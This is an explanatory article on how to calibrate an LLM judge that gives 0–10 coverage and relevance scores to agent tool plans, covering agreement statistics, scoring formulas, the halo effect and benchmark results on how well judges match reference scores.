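# Calibrating an LLM judge's 0–10 scores for agent tool plans with anchored rubrics and few-shot examples

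## What an LLM judge of tool plans does, and what calibrating it means

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate another system's output, usually because having humans rate all of it would be too slow or expensive. Developers first used these judges mostly on text, such as chatbot answers and summaries, and now also use them on agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes an agent as a system that observes its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and checks the result, repeating this until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. An agent built on a language model acts mostly by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a flight database or write to a calendar. Each tool comes with a schema, a short machine-readable description of its name, purpose and arguments.

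A tool plan is the list of tool calls that an agent proposes for a request before any of them runs. Suppose a user wants the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon added to their calendar, and the agent has tools for searching flights, booking flights, adding calendar entries and checking the weather. A sensible plan searches for flights and then adds a calendar entry. A plan that only searches is worse, and so is one that also books the flight, which the user didn't ask for. For some requests, the plan should be empty.

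### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

The judge's prompt contains the user's request, the available tools with their schemas, and the agent's plan. The judge returns two integers from 0 to 10 and a short reason. The integers score coverage (how much of what the request needs is in the plan) and relevance (how much of the plan is needed for the request). For the Lisbon plan that searches and stops, a judge might return coverage 5, relevance 10, and the reason that the plan doesn't use the calendar.

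No published study seems to test exactly this arrangement, though each of its parts is in use somewhere. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges the same three inputs but asked for four scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, with a one-sentence justification per score. The judges in *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of trading agents, return 0–10 scores for tool relevance and information coverage, along with two other scores and a reason of at most 60 words, but they see the whole completed run, including tool outputs. The plan-quality judge in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) is closer in that respect. It gets the goal, the tools and the initial plan, and is told to ignore anything that happened later.

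A prompt that simply asks for a number leaves the scale largely undefined. Roitman's template prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity but doesn't say what separates a 6 from a 7, and the *LiveMACE* prompt has a single line per score. A rubric supplies the missing detail. It is the set of scoring instructions in the judge's prompt, and an anchored rubric ties points or ranges on the scale to features that a reader can observe in the plan. A score band is one such range, for example 4–6, with a written description of the plans that belong in it. A demonstration is a complete worked case in the prompt (request, tools, plan, scores and usually a reason), and few-shot prompting means including a few of them.

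Roitman advises including at least two worked examples per rating level in guidelines for human annotators, with some borderline cases among them. On a 0–10 scale, that means at least 22 examples for each of the two ratings, which is a good reason to describe bands of scores rather than single points.

### Why judge a plan before it runs, and why a program can't do it

Running a plan and checking the result is sometimes enough, but some calls send emails or spend money and are hard to undo. Running plans at scale also requires a live system or a faithful copy of one. Results also depend on luck as well as the quality of the plan. A good plan can fail because the airline's server is down, and a poor one may reach the right answer by chance. The prompt in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* instructs the judge to decide whether the plan was a good strategy when it was written, regardless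 of the outcome.

The drawback is that an ordinary LLM judge has only the text in its prompt, so it can't check a plan against anything else. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, contrasts this kind of judge with an agentic one, which can retrieve a document or inspect the state of a workspace and base its verdict on what it finds.

An ordinary program can score a plan if somebody has written down the correct one. Verma and colleagues built a program that applies four formulas, each comparing the proposed calls with the correct ones. Its coverage score, for instance, is the share of the tools in the correct plan that the proposal also names. Without a correct plan, these formulas can't be used. A program can still confirm that every tool exists and that every required argument is present, but the Lisbon plan that books an unwanted flight would pass that check, because catching the error requires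 interpreting the request.

Verma and colleagues say that in deployment there is commonly no correct plan to compare against. Judging is also harder without one. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) used 720 human-annotated samples to choose its judge, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the annotators 92.22% of the time with reference answers and 80.83% without them.

### Three things called calibration

Papers on LLM judges use the word "calibration" for at least three different jobs, and they don't always keep them apart.

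Calibration most often means making a judge's scores match reference scores, which are either given by people or computed from a known correct plan. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) observes that some judges consistently score above or below human annotators. It corrects this with isotonic calibration, which fits a rule for converting each judge's scores into human ones. The rule can stretch or squeeze the scale but never reverses the order of the scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) also leaves the judge unchanged and learns a map from its scores to human ratings by matching the two distributions quantile by quantile. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers yes-or-no judgments. People and the judge both label a calibration set, which shows how often the judge recognises right answers as right and wrong ones as wrong, and the method uses those two rates to correct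 the judge's estimate of overall accuracy. All three methods correct scores after the judge has given them, and a developer can combine them with score bands and demonstrations, which are supposed to get the scores right in the first place.

Calibration can also mean making scores repeatable, so that the same plan gets the same score today and next week, in a fresh context, and after the provider updates the model. Each separate occasion of judging is a session. Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same plan agree, whether or not they are right.

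Finally, calibration can refer to a judge's stated confidence. If a judge gives its verdicts 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats confidence as a "distinct measurement problem", which seems right. Roitman does not separate confidence from agreement with humans. He introduces calibration as aligning a judge's scores with human judgments, then measures it with expected calibration error. But a judge can have well-calibrated confidence and still score many plans wrongly. If it gives every score 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated even though 40% of its scores are wrong.

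A judge that returns two integers and a reason gives no confidence estimate, so rubrics and demonstrations only need to help it match the reference and give the same score when it judges the same plan again.

### Measuring agreement with a reference

In another made-up example, people score five plans 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8, and the judge scores the same plans 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10.

Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the reference score. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. Both are needed, because a judge that is 2 points too high on half the plans and 2 points too low on the rest has a bias of zero and a mean absolute error of 2.

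Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. Both equal 1 here because adding 2 to every score changes neither the order nor the spacing. A developer who checked only correlation would find no problem with the judge. But with a pass mark of 7, people pass two of the five plans and the judge passes three.

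Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, corrected for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of exact matches and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The correction is large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and found that "85% agreement" with people amounted to a kappa of about 0.48.

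Plain kappa treats a disagreement between 7 and 8 the same as one between 0 and 10, so it is a poor fit for an 11-point scale. For ordered ratings, Roitman recommends weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more. He also warns that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one category dominates, as would happen if nearly all plans deserved a 9.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, and on numeric scales it can account for how far apart the ratings are.

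The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation, or ICC(A,1), is probably the most useful single figure for 0–10 scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer it to Pearson correlation because it penalises a constant offset. For $n$ plans and $k$ raters,

$$\mathrm{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{n\,(M_{\text{plans}} - M_{\text{rest}})}{n\,M_{\text{plans}} + k\,M_{\text{raters}} + (nk - n - k)\,M_{\text{rest}}}$$

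The three $M$ terms are mean squares from an analysis of variance. $M_{\text{plans}}$ reflects how much the plans differ from one another, $M_{\text{raters}}$ reflects how much the raters' averages differ, and $M_{\text{rest}}$ reflects the remaining disagreement. In the illustration, $n$ is 5 and $k$ is 2, counting the human scores as one rater and the judge as the other. $M_{\text{plans}}$ is 16.4, $M_{\text{raters}}$ is 10, and $M_{\text{rest}}$ is 0 because the gap between the human and judge scores is the same for every plan. The ICC is therefore (5 × 16.4) / (5 × 16.4 + 2 × 10) = 82/102, or about 0.80.

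| Measure | Value for the five plans |
|---|---|
| Bias | +2 |
| Mean absolute error | 2 |
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa, exact matches only | −0.14 |
| Cohen's kappa, weighted by distance | 0.40 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, for numeric scales | 0.76 |
| ICC(A,1) | 0.80 |

The ranking is perfect and every score is wrong. Depending on the measure, the same judge looks flawless, fairly good or worse than chance.

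The ICC is 0.80 even though the judge is 2 points off on every plan, because these plans differ so much in quality that the offset is small by comparison. If people had scored the plans 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, the same +2 offset would give an ICC of 0.20. Li and colleagues saw something similar with real ratings. On a 0–10 scale, the average of six LLM judges differed from the average of twelve people by about 1.1 points on sentence-similarity items and 1.2 points on summaries. Despite these similar gaps, the ICC was 0.878 for the similarity items and 0.463 for the summaries, even though correlation on the summaries was fairly high. So it makes sense to report bias and mean absolute error alongside the ICC.

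Judges that rank well but score badly also appear in published studies. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1000. Each judge's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples, each containing raw decompiler output and a version that a language model had cleaned up. The two rankings correlated at 0.77, but the gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. The sample is tiny, and the human's scores could be the inaccurate ones, but a rank correlation wouldn't have revealed the problem in either case.

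### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

If the judge in the five-plan illustration returns 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 every time, its reliability is perfect but its bias is still +2. Norman and colleagues found this combination of reliability and bias in two real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had test–retest reliability (a judge's agreement with itself when it rates the same items again) above 0.95, but both favoured answers based on their position in the prompt. With every pair shown in both orders, one position's share of wins was about 19 percentage points away from an even split for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

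Averaging many calls makes a score more stable but doesn't correct its bias. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased number." Poor reliability also limits accuracy. A judge that gives a plan 4 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday misses a reference score of 6 both times, even though its average is right.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends checking a judge both against itself, over repeated runs, and against independent human ratings. ("Reliability" in the title has the broader meaning of general trustworthiness.) Measuring accuracy takes much more work than running the judge twice to measure repeatability, because somebody has to produce reference scores, so it's tempting to check only repeatability.

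## Coverage and relevance: what the two ratings measure

People can't produce reference scores for tool plans until they agree on what the two ratings measure. Both ratings compare the tools in the plan with the tools the request needs. Coverage is the share of the needed tools that the plan includes, and relevance is the share of the plan's tools that the request needs. If $N$ is the set of needed tools and $P$ is the set of tools in the plan,

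$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N \cap P|}{|N|} \qquad\qquad \text{relevance} = \frac{|N \cap P|}{|P|}$$

where $|N \cap P|$ is the number of tools that appear in both sets. To get a 0–10 score, multiply the fraction by 10 and round to the nearest whole number, rounding halves up. A plan with two of three needed tools therefore gets a coverage of 7. The relevance formula would divide by zero for an empty plan, so empty plans need a rule of their own.

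In statistics and search engineering, these fractions are called recall (coverage) and precision (relevance). Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) compute the same two fractions in *FinMCP-Bench*, a test of agents that answer financial questions, and call them tool recall and tool precision. Google Cloud's documentation page *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes similar measures that count individual calls instead of distinct tools.

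All these measures start from a list of the correct tools. Without one, an LLM judge has to work out $N$ from the request and the available tools, and then estimate both fractions, so it can make a mistake at either step.

### A flight to Rome and the weather there

Suppose a user asks for a flight from Oslo to Rome on 3 May and wants to know whether it will rain there. The agent has four tools: `search_flights`, `get_weather`, `search_hotels` and `convert_currency`. The request needs the first two. Here are the scores for four possible plans:

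| Plan | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and weather | 10 | 10 |
| Flights only | 5 | 10 |
| All four tools | 10 | 5 |
| Hotels only | 0 | 0 |

Verma and colleagues, whose program scores plans against a known correct one, divide the job differently. Their coverage score uses the same formula as above, so extra calls don't affect it. Their tool-selection score subtracts extra tools and missing tools together:

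$$\text{tool selection} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|P \setminus N| + |N \setminus P|}{|N|}\right)$$

$P \setminus N$ is the set of extra tools and $N \setminus P$ is the set of missing ones. The plan with all four tools has two extras and nothing missing, so it scores 1 − 2/2 = 0, even though its coverage score is 1.

The program also scores the order of the calls and their arguments. If the correct plan calls tools $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and the agent's plan calls $g_1, \dots, g_m$, the sequence score is the number of positions at which the two lists match, divided by the length of the correct plan:

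$$\text{sequence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{\min(m,n)} \mathbb{1}[g_i = e_i]$$

The parameter-structure score is the average of the scores for each call in the agent's plan. A call gets 1 if its argument names match the correct ones exactly, 0.5 if it has all the correct names plus extra ones, and 0 if it is missing a correct name or its tool isn't in the correct plan.

If the plans list their tools in the order given above and use the right argument names, the four scores are:

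| Plan | Tool selection | Coverage | Sequence | Parameter structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights and weather | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flights only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All four tools | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hotels only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tool-selection score is 0 both for a plan that answers the whole request and for one that answers none of it. The score also doesn't show whether a plan leaves out needed tools or adds extra ones. A plan with flights, weather and hotels would score 0.5, the same as a plan with only flights.

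The parameter structure score is the closest to relevance. When all the argument names are right, it equals the share of calls that use a needed tool, which is why its column matches the relevance scores in the first table.

Coverage and relevance are easy to confuse. In one of Verma and colleagues' case studies, the correct plan for a power-grid request has two tools, and the agent's plan has both plus an extra one. Their formula gives a coverage of 1, but they list coverage as 0.67, which is the plan's relevance, and explain that the extra call lowered the score.

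### Where the definitions need help

**Tools that do the same job.** If the agent also has a `get_forecast` tool that returns the same information as `get_weather`, a plan that uses `search_flights` and `get_forecast` answers the user completely. However, the plan scores only 5 on both ratings if $N$ contains `get_weather` but not `get_forecast`.

This happens in practice. Verma and colleagues had human annotators check their program's scores for 120 plans, with one annotator per plan. The annotators accepted the coverage score for 118 plans and the tool-selection score for 111. Some of the rejected scores involved pairs of equivalent tools, such as `validate_jurisdictional_limits` and `assess_jurisdictional_limits`. (The annotators could see the program's scores and the correct plan, which may have made them more inclined to agree.)

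A simple fix is to make $N$ a list of needs, such as "the weather in Rome on 3 May", and let any suitable tool meet each need. The forecast plan then scores 10 for both coverage and relevance. A plan that calls both weather tools scores 10 for coverage but 7 for relevance, because one of its three calls is redundant.

Overlapping tools can still complement each other. In *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026) study agents that answer business questions about customer calls. One tool queries a database and another searches call transcripts, and some parts of a question need both. Their evaluation marks a plan down if it uses only one tool where both would clearly help. A judge can't always tell from two tool descriptions whether the tools are alternatives or complements, so it helps to specify this in the rubric.

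**Harmless extra checks.** Suppose the plan also calls `convert_currency` to check the fare in kroner. The user didn't ask for that, so relevance falls to 7. Some people would consider this too harsh, and the annotators in the study above accepted some sensible extra calls. When no correct plan is available, Verma and colleagues tell their LLM judges to treat a tool as valid if it plausibly helps answer the query. Under that instruction, the currency check could get full marks.

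The main argument for strictness is that extras can do harm. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents that use tools on tasks involving images, includes precision because unnecessary calls waste resources. Irrelevant material can also distract an agent.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* using skills, which are instruction files that an agent can load when needed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.2% of tasks when only the relevant skills were available and 43.5% when the researchers added distracting ones. The share of its runs that loaded every relevant skill fell from 49% to 31%. But Qwen3.5 did slightly better with the distracting skills, and offering an agent irrelevant instructions isn't the same as making an unnecessary tool call. So this is fairly weak evidence for penalising a currency check. Either policy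 seems workable, as long as the rubric specifies one.

**The right tool with the wrong arguments.** Suppose a user wants a flight to Rome and the weather forecast there. A plan that searches for the right flight but checks the weather in Oslo scores 10 for both coverage and relevance, because it includes both needed tools. It would also get the full score of 1 on all four of Verma and colleagues' measures, which compare the names of arguments but not their values. They also tell their LLM judges to ignore the values. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that plans everything in advance often has to use placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. But "Oslo" is an actual value, and it's wrong, so the user won't get the forecast for Rome.

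Other benchmarks handle arguments differently. *UniToolCall* (2026) reports a strict precision and a flexible one, which gives credit whenever the tool's name is right. Zhou and colleagues pair each correct call with at most one of the agent's calls. The two must use the same tool, and a language-embedding model must rate their text, including arguments, as similar enough. An unpaired call that replaces a needed one lowers both recall and precision, so if the Oslo weather call failed to match, the plan would score 5 on both ratings. But it might well match, because it differs from the correct call by a single word.

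An LLM judge should be better at this kind of comparison if the rubric includes it. If the needed item is "the weather in Rome on 3 May" rather than just `get_weather`, the call for Oslo's weather doesn't meet the need.

Counting needed calls instead of tool names also accounts for repeated use of a tool. If a user wants the weather in both Rome and Milan, a plan with one call to `get_weather` has full coverage when the formula counts distinct tools, but only half when it counts calls. A plan that makes the same flight search five times and checks the weather once has a relevance of 10 if the formula counts tools and 3 if it counts calls.

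Neither rating depends on the order of the calls. That's fine for the Rome request, since the agent can search for flights and check the weather in either order. It's a problem for requests like the earlier Lisbon one, where the agent has to find a flight before it can add it to the calendar, because a plan with those two calls reversed still scores 10 on both coverage and relevance.

Comparing the position of each step with a correct plan is too strict. If the agent checks the weather before searching for flights, the sequence score falls from 1 to 0, although nothing is wrong with the plan. Verma and colleagues give a real example where a user asks whether a purchase looks unusual. The correct plan checks the purchase's timing, then its amount, then combines the results. The agent's plan swapped the two checks, and the program gave it 0.33 for sequence. An LLM judge, QwQ-32B, gave it 1,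 which seems like the better score.

Each call should come after the calls it depends on. Nathan and colleagues have agents list these dependencies for each step, which makes them easier to check.

**Ambiguous requests.** If the user says only "help me plan a trip from Oslo to Rome on 3 May", it's unclear what belongs in $N$. Consider a plan that searches for flights and hotels:

| What the request needs | Coverage | Relevance |
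|---|---|---|
| Flights | 10 | 5 |
| Flights and hotels | 10 | 10 |
| Flights, hotels and weather | 7 | 10 |

Judges can score the same plan differently, even when their arithmetic is right, if they disagree about which steps belong. In the human check of Verma and colleagues' program, agreement was lowest, at 85%, for requests with optional steps, which they attribute to the difficulty of deciding whether such steps belonged. A rubric can reduce this inconsistency with a rule, such as counting only what the user explicitly asked for. The rule will sometimes be wrong, but judges who follow it will score against the same list.

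### Faults that neither rating catches

With the basic set formulas, a plan can score 10 for both coverage and relevance despite wrong arguments, a wrong order or pointless repetition. Scoring the calls a task needs penalizes the wrong arguments and the repetition, but not the wrong order.

The formulas also give every tool equal weight. Leaving out the flight search lowers coverage as much as leaving out the weather check, though the user probably cares more about the flight. An extra call that books a non-refundable ticket lowers relevance as much as one that converts a currency. I would flag risky calls separately. If they carried a larger relevance penalty instead, a 5 could mean either several harmless extra calls or a single expensive one.

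Nathan and colleagues use seven metrics that add up to 100 points. Two of the metrics roughly correspond to coverage (25 points) and one to relevance (10 points). The two ratings therefore leave out roughly 65 points, which are for criteria such as whether each tool suits the instruction it receives, whether each step is a single operation, and whether the plan's format and dependencies are correct. Ordinary code can check some of these, especially the format.

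### Why not use a single rating?

The usual way to combine the two fractions is F1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{relevance}}{\text{coverage} + \text{relevance}}$$

The flights-only plan and the all-four plan both have an F1 of 0.67. But the flights-only plan leaves half the request unanswered, so its agent needs to call more tools. The all-four plan answers the whole request but does unnecessary work, so its agent needs to call fewer.

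Real models show the same pattern. On requests in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark that need several tools, two models have almost the same F1:

| Model | Recall (coverage) | Precision (relevance) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.6% | 28.3% | 38.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 28.1% | 58.2% | 37.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B calls too many tools and Seed-OSS-36B misses too many. But on requests that need only one tool, Seed-OSS-36B also calls too many, with 72.4% recall and 35.6% precision. So a developer can't measure a model's tendency once and assume it applies to every kind of request.

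Which fault is more common also depends on the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that models often call several tools when one is enough. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), missing tools were the most frequent kind of tool-selection error. For o1-mini, they made up 62% of these errors, compared with 3% for extra tools. (The rest were calls to tools that didn't exist.)

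Neither rating is much use alone, because an agent can get perfect coverage by calling every tool it has, and can often get perfect relevance by making one safe call and stopping. A developer who has both ratings can set a separate pass mark for each. It makes sense to set a higher mark for coverage when calls only look things up, and for relevance when they spend money or change records.

### The halo effect

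Two ratings are more informative than one only if the judge keeps them separate. The halo effect is the tendency for a rater's overall impression, or their view of one quality, to influence their ratings of other qualities. For instance, a judge might give the all-four plan a relevance of 8 instead of 5 because the plan answers the whole request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) traces the concern to Edward Thorndike's 1920 work on human raters.

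LLM judges may have the same problem. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that LLMs' scores for different qualities of a text correlated with each other much more strongly than human scores did, even when the judge was GPT-4.

A correlation between ratings isn't necessarily a halo effect, because good work is often good in several ways. Coverage and relevance are especially likely to correlate without one, because their formulas share a numerator. A plan that includes none of the needed tools gets 0 on both, and a perfect plan gets 10 on both.

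Sunkavalli tried to separate the two explanations for essay scores by using a statistical model to account for essay quality and rater severity, then measuring the correlation that remained. An initial comparison suggested that LLM judges had at least as much halo as trained humans, but the two groups had scored different essays with different rubrics. When LLMs and two human raters scored the same essays on the same qualities, no LLM had more halo than the human with the higher level. On one set of essays, the median for the LLMs was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the humans. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the results depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted.

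The obvious remedy is to ask for each rating in a separate call. When Sunkavalli did this with six cheaper judges, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Separate calls also keep the order of the questions from affecting the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored several qualities of stories and summaries in one prompt, and a quality's position in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. In the worst case, the average score moved by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

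It's less clear that separate calls make the scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch ran LLM judges both ways on essays, chatbot replies and other text with human ratings, and reached the same main conclusions about how the judges compared with cheaper classifiers. They also note that separate calls increase the cost by much less than they increase the number of requests. With only two ratings, trying both ways costs little.

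None of these experiments measured halo in ratings of tool plans, but a developer could do so with plans like flights-only and all-four, where the correct coverage and relevance ratings are 5 points apart. If a judge's two ratings are consistently closer than that, the cause could be halo or a general tendency to avoid low scores. Halo is more likely if the gap widens when the judge gives each rating in a separate call.

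## How closely judges' ratings of tool plans match a known answer

*AgentJudgeBench*, the largest test of LLM judges on tool plans, compares judges' scores with those of the program from the last section. Each judge scores every plan twice, once with the correct plan in its prompt and once without it. Judging without it is closer to real use.

### How the test works

Verma and colleagues used an automated pipeline to generate 3,808 records from 15 business domains, such as IT support and contract management. Each record has a user request, between 8 and 19 tools, and a correct plan of two to five calls. They chose synthetic data because the test requires a correct plan for every request, and company logs rarely include one. However, real requests may be different, and nobody has repeated the test on them.

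Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard version, with the same correct plan but increasingly vague wording. Three language models checked 198 sets of these requests. All three agreed that the hard version was harder than the medium one in 93.9% of sets, but that medium was harder than easy in only 58.1%, so comparisons between easy and hard are the safest. They all agreed that the hard version still called for the same plan in only 76.8% of sets. If a vaguer request allows other good plans, a judge can be right to disagree with the program.

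Five models wrote the plans: SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4. The six judges were GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The researchers accessed the commercial models in April 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. After dropping empty or unreadable plans, they had 321,648 plan-judge pairs, each scored with and without the correct plan.

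The judges scored every plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on tool selection, parameter structure, sequence and query coverage. The program used its formulas to score the plans on the same four metrics.

### What the alignment score means

For each metric, let $p$ be the program's score and $\ell$ the judge's. Then

$$\text{alignment} = 100 \times \left(1 - \text{average of } |p - \ell|\right)$$

where the average covers all four metrics and all the plans. An alignment of 80% therefore means that the judge is off by 0.2 on average, which would be 2 points on a 0–10 scale.

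For example, the earlier plan searches for flights to Rome but doesn't check the weather. The program gives it 0.5 each for tool selection, coverage and sequence, and 1 for parameter structure. A judge that gives 0.5 for coverage and 1 for everything else is off by 0.5 on two of the four metrics, so its alignment is 75%.

Even an ideal judge can't reach a 100% match, because judges can give only three scores. If a plan has two of the three tools it needs, its coverage is 0.67. The closest score a judge can give is 0.5, for a match of 83%.

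A bigger problem is that most of the plans are good, so a judge can do well without reading them. A judge that gives every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the program's average score, which is between about 66% and 96%, depending on which model wrote the plans and how hard the requests were. This is a much better baseline than the 50% that Verma and colleagues say a judge would average if its scores were unrelated to the program's.

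### Alignment falls as requests get harder

Here are the results for hard requests, with the full-marks judge for comparison:

| Model that wrote the plans | Full-marks judge | Six judges, without the correct plan | Six judges, with the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
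| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |

(The full-marks column is the program's average score. It's only a rough comparison, because different ways of averaging over the types of plan can shift figures by up to 1.5 points.)

Judges that aren't given the correct plan beat the full-marks judge by at most about 8 points, and they don't beat it at all on Llama-3.3-70B's plans.

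Verma and colleagues describe a "structural ceiling" of 77–82% on hard requests without the correct plan, which bigger judges can't exceed. Their figures fit that range only loosely. Results for three of the five sets of plans are roughly within it, but those for Llama-3.3-70B's plans are above it and those for SmolLM3-3B's are well below. The six judges' results are close together on every set of plans, even though the judges range from a 20-billion-parameter model to some of the best commercial models of the time.

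Much of this is probably because judges are instructed to give a plan 1 unless it has a clear structural fault. If they mostly comply, they all score somewhat like the full-marks judge, and their alignment depends mainly on how good the plans are.

The same reasoning applies to the effect of difficulty. For every combination of judge and plan-writing model, alignment was lower on hard requests than on easy ones. On average, it fell as follows:

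| | Easy | Hard | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-marks judge | 88.9% | 75.5% | 13.5 |
| Six judges, without the correct plan | 90.5% | 78.6% | 11.9 |
| Six judges, with the correct plan | 88.9% | 80.9% | 8.0 |

The full-marks judge becomes less accurate only because the plans get worse. The real judges detect some of the extra faults but miss most of them when they aren't given the correct plan. They detect more when they are given it.

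Combining judges doesn't help much. The average of all six reached 79.5% on hard requests without the correct plan, about the same as the best single judge. This suggests that the judges tend to miss the same faults.

Plan structure also matters. When judges could see the correct plan, they did best (about 93%) on plans where one call leads to several independent calls, since each can be checked separately. They did worst (roughly 80–88%) on plans where a call combines the results of several earlier ones and on plans that loop.

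### Judges agree with each other only moderately

When judges could see the correct plan, two judges gave exactly the same score 79.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.42. Kappa was highest between QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B (0.61) and lowest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B (0.23).

Almost all the disagreements in these two pairs involved a score of 0.5. In 18.2% of cases, Claude gave full marks where GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5. Across judges, the share of 0.5 scores ranged from 12.2% for Gemini to 28.2% for GPT-5.4.

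Without the correct plan, exact agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.56 because the judges nearly all gave full marks. The rise is therefore not evidence that they became more accurate.

Verma and colleagues also converted the scores to pass or fail, which changed the ranking of the judges almost completely. However, their conversion turns every 0.5 into whichever verdict matches the program, so it rewards judges for giving half marks and isn't a fair test of pass–fail judging.

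GPT-5.4 judged its own plans as well as other models' plans. It didn't favour its own overall, but it scored their sequence 0.17 higher than the program did. The largest such excess for the other models' plans was 0.008. The researchers couldn't establish the cause.

### Coverage is the easiest metric to match

Coverage is the metric that carries over most directly to the 0–10 ratings, since the program computes it with the same formula. It's also where judges come closest to the program. These are the ranges across the six judges, averaged over difficulty levels:

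| Metric | Without the correct plan | With the correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| Query coverage | 89.5–92.3% | 92.5–94.0% |
| Parameter structure | 88.2–89.9% | 86.5–90.0% |
| Tool selection | 81.7–84.7% | 70.7–88.7% |
| Sequence | 79.4–80.7% | 64.2–86.4% |

On a 0–10 scale, the coverage results would correspond to an average error of about 0.8 to 1.1 points without the correct plan and 0.6 to 0.8 with it. Seeing the correct plan helped all six judges on this metric, by 1 to 3 percentage points.

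This is encouraging, but the full-marks problem applies here too. If most plans include nearly all the needed tools, a judge that gave full marks without checking would also get a high coverage alignment. The average error is also a poor measure of how well the judge scores the plans that matter most, those missing something important.

No equivalent result exists for relevance. Tool selection is the closest metric because it covers unnecessary tools, but it also counts missing ones, and the judges' instructions don't match the program's formula. The program gives 0 to the earlier Rome plan that calls all four tools, while the judge's instructions reserve 0 for a selection that is unrelated to the request or fundamentally wrong. A judge that follows its instructions perfectly will therefore disagree with the program.

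The sequence metric has a similar mismatch. The judges' instructions cover only whether the order is logical, while the program compares positions. Some of the judges' apparent errors therefore come from differences in definition.

### Why seeing the correct plan made two judges worse

Showing a judge the correct plan ought to help. On the plans from the four models other than GPT-5.4, the average effects were:

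| Judge | Change in alignment |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +3.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.9 |

Almost all of the drop in alignment was in sequence scores. Gemini's alignment on sequence fell from 80.4% to 64.2%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 80.7% to 72.3%. Gemini's other three metrics changed by a percentage point or less.

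Verma and colleagues attribute this to over-anchoring. They say the two judges treat the order in the correct plan as the only acceptable one and mark down plans that do the same thing in a different order. This is hard to reconcile with how alignment works, because the program also marks down any departure from that order. A judge that did the same should agree with the program more, not less.

Their case studies show the opposite fault. In one, a user asks about a cheese's bacterial growth rate, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The agent's plan leaves out the shelf-life call, and the program gives it 0.67 for sequence. When Gemini sees the correct plan, it gives the agent's plan 1 and doesn't mention the missing call. Without the correct plan, Gemini gives 0.5 and complains about a repeated call, but it also fails to notice the missing one.

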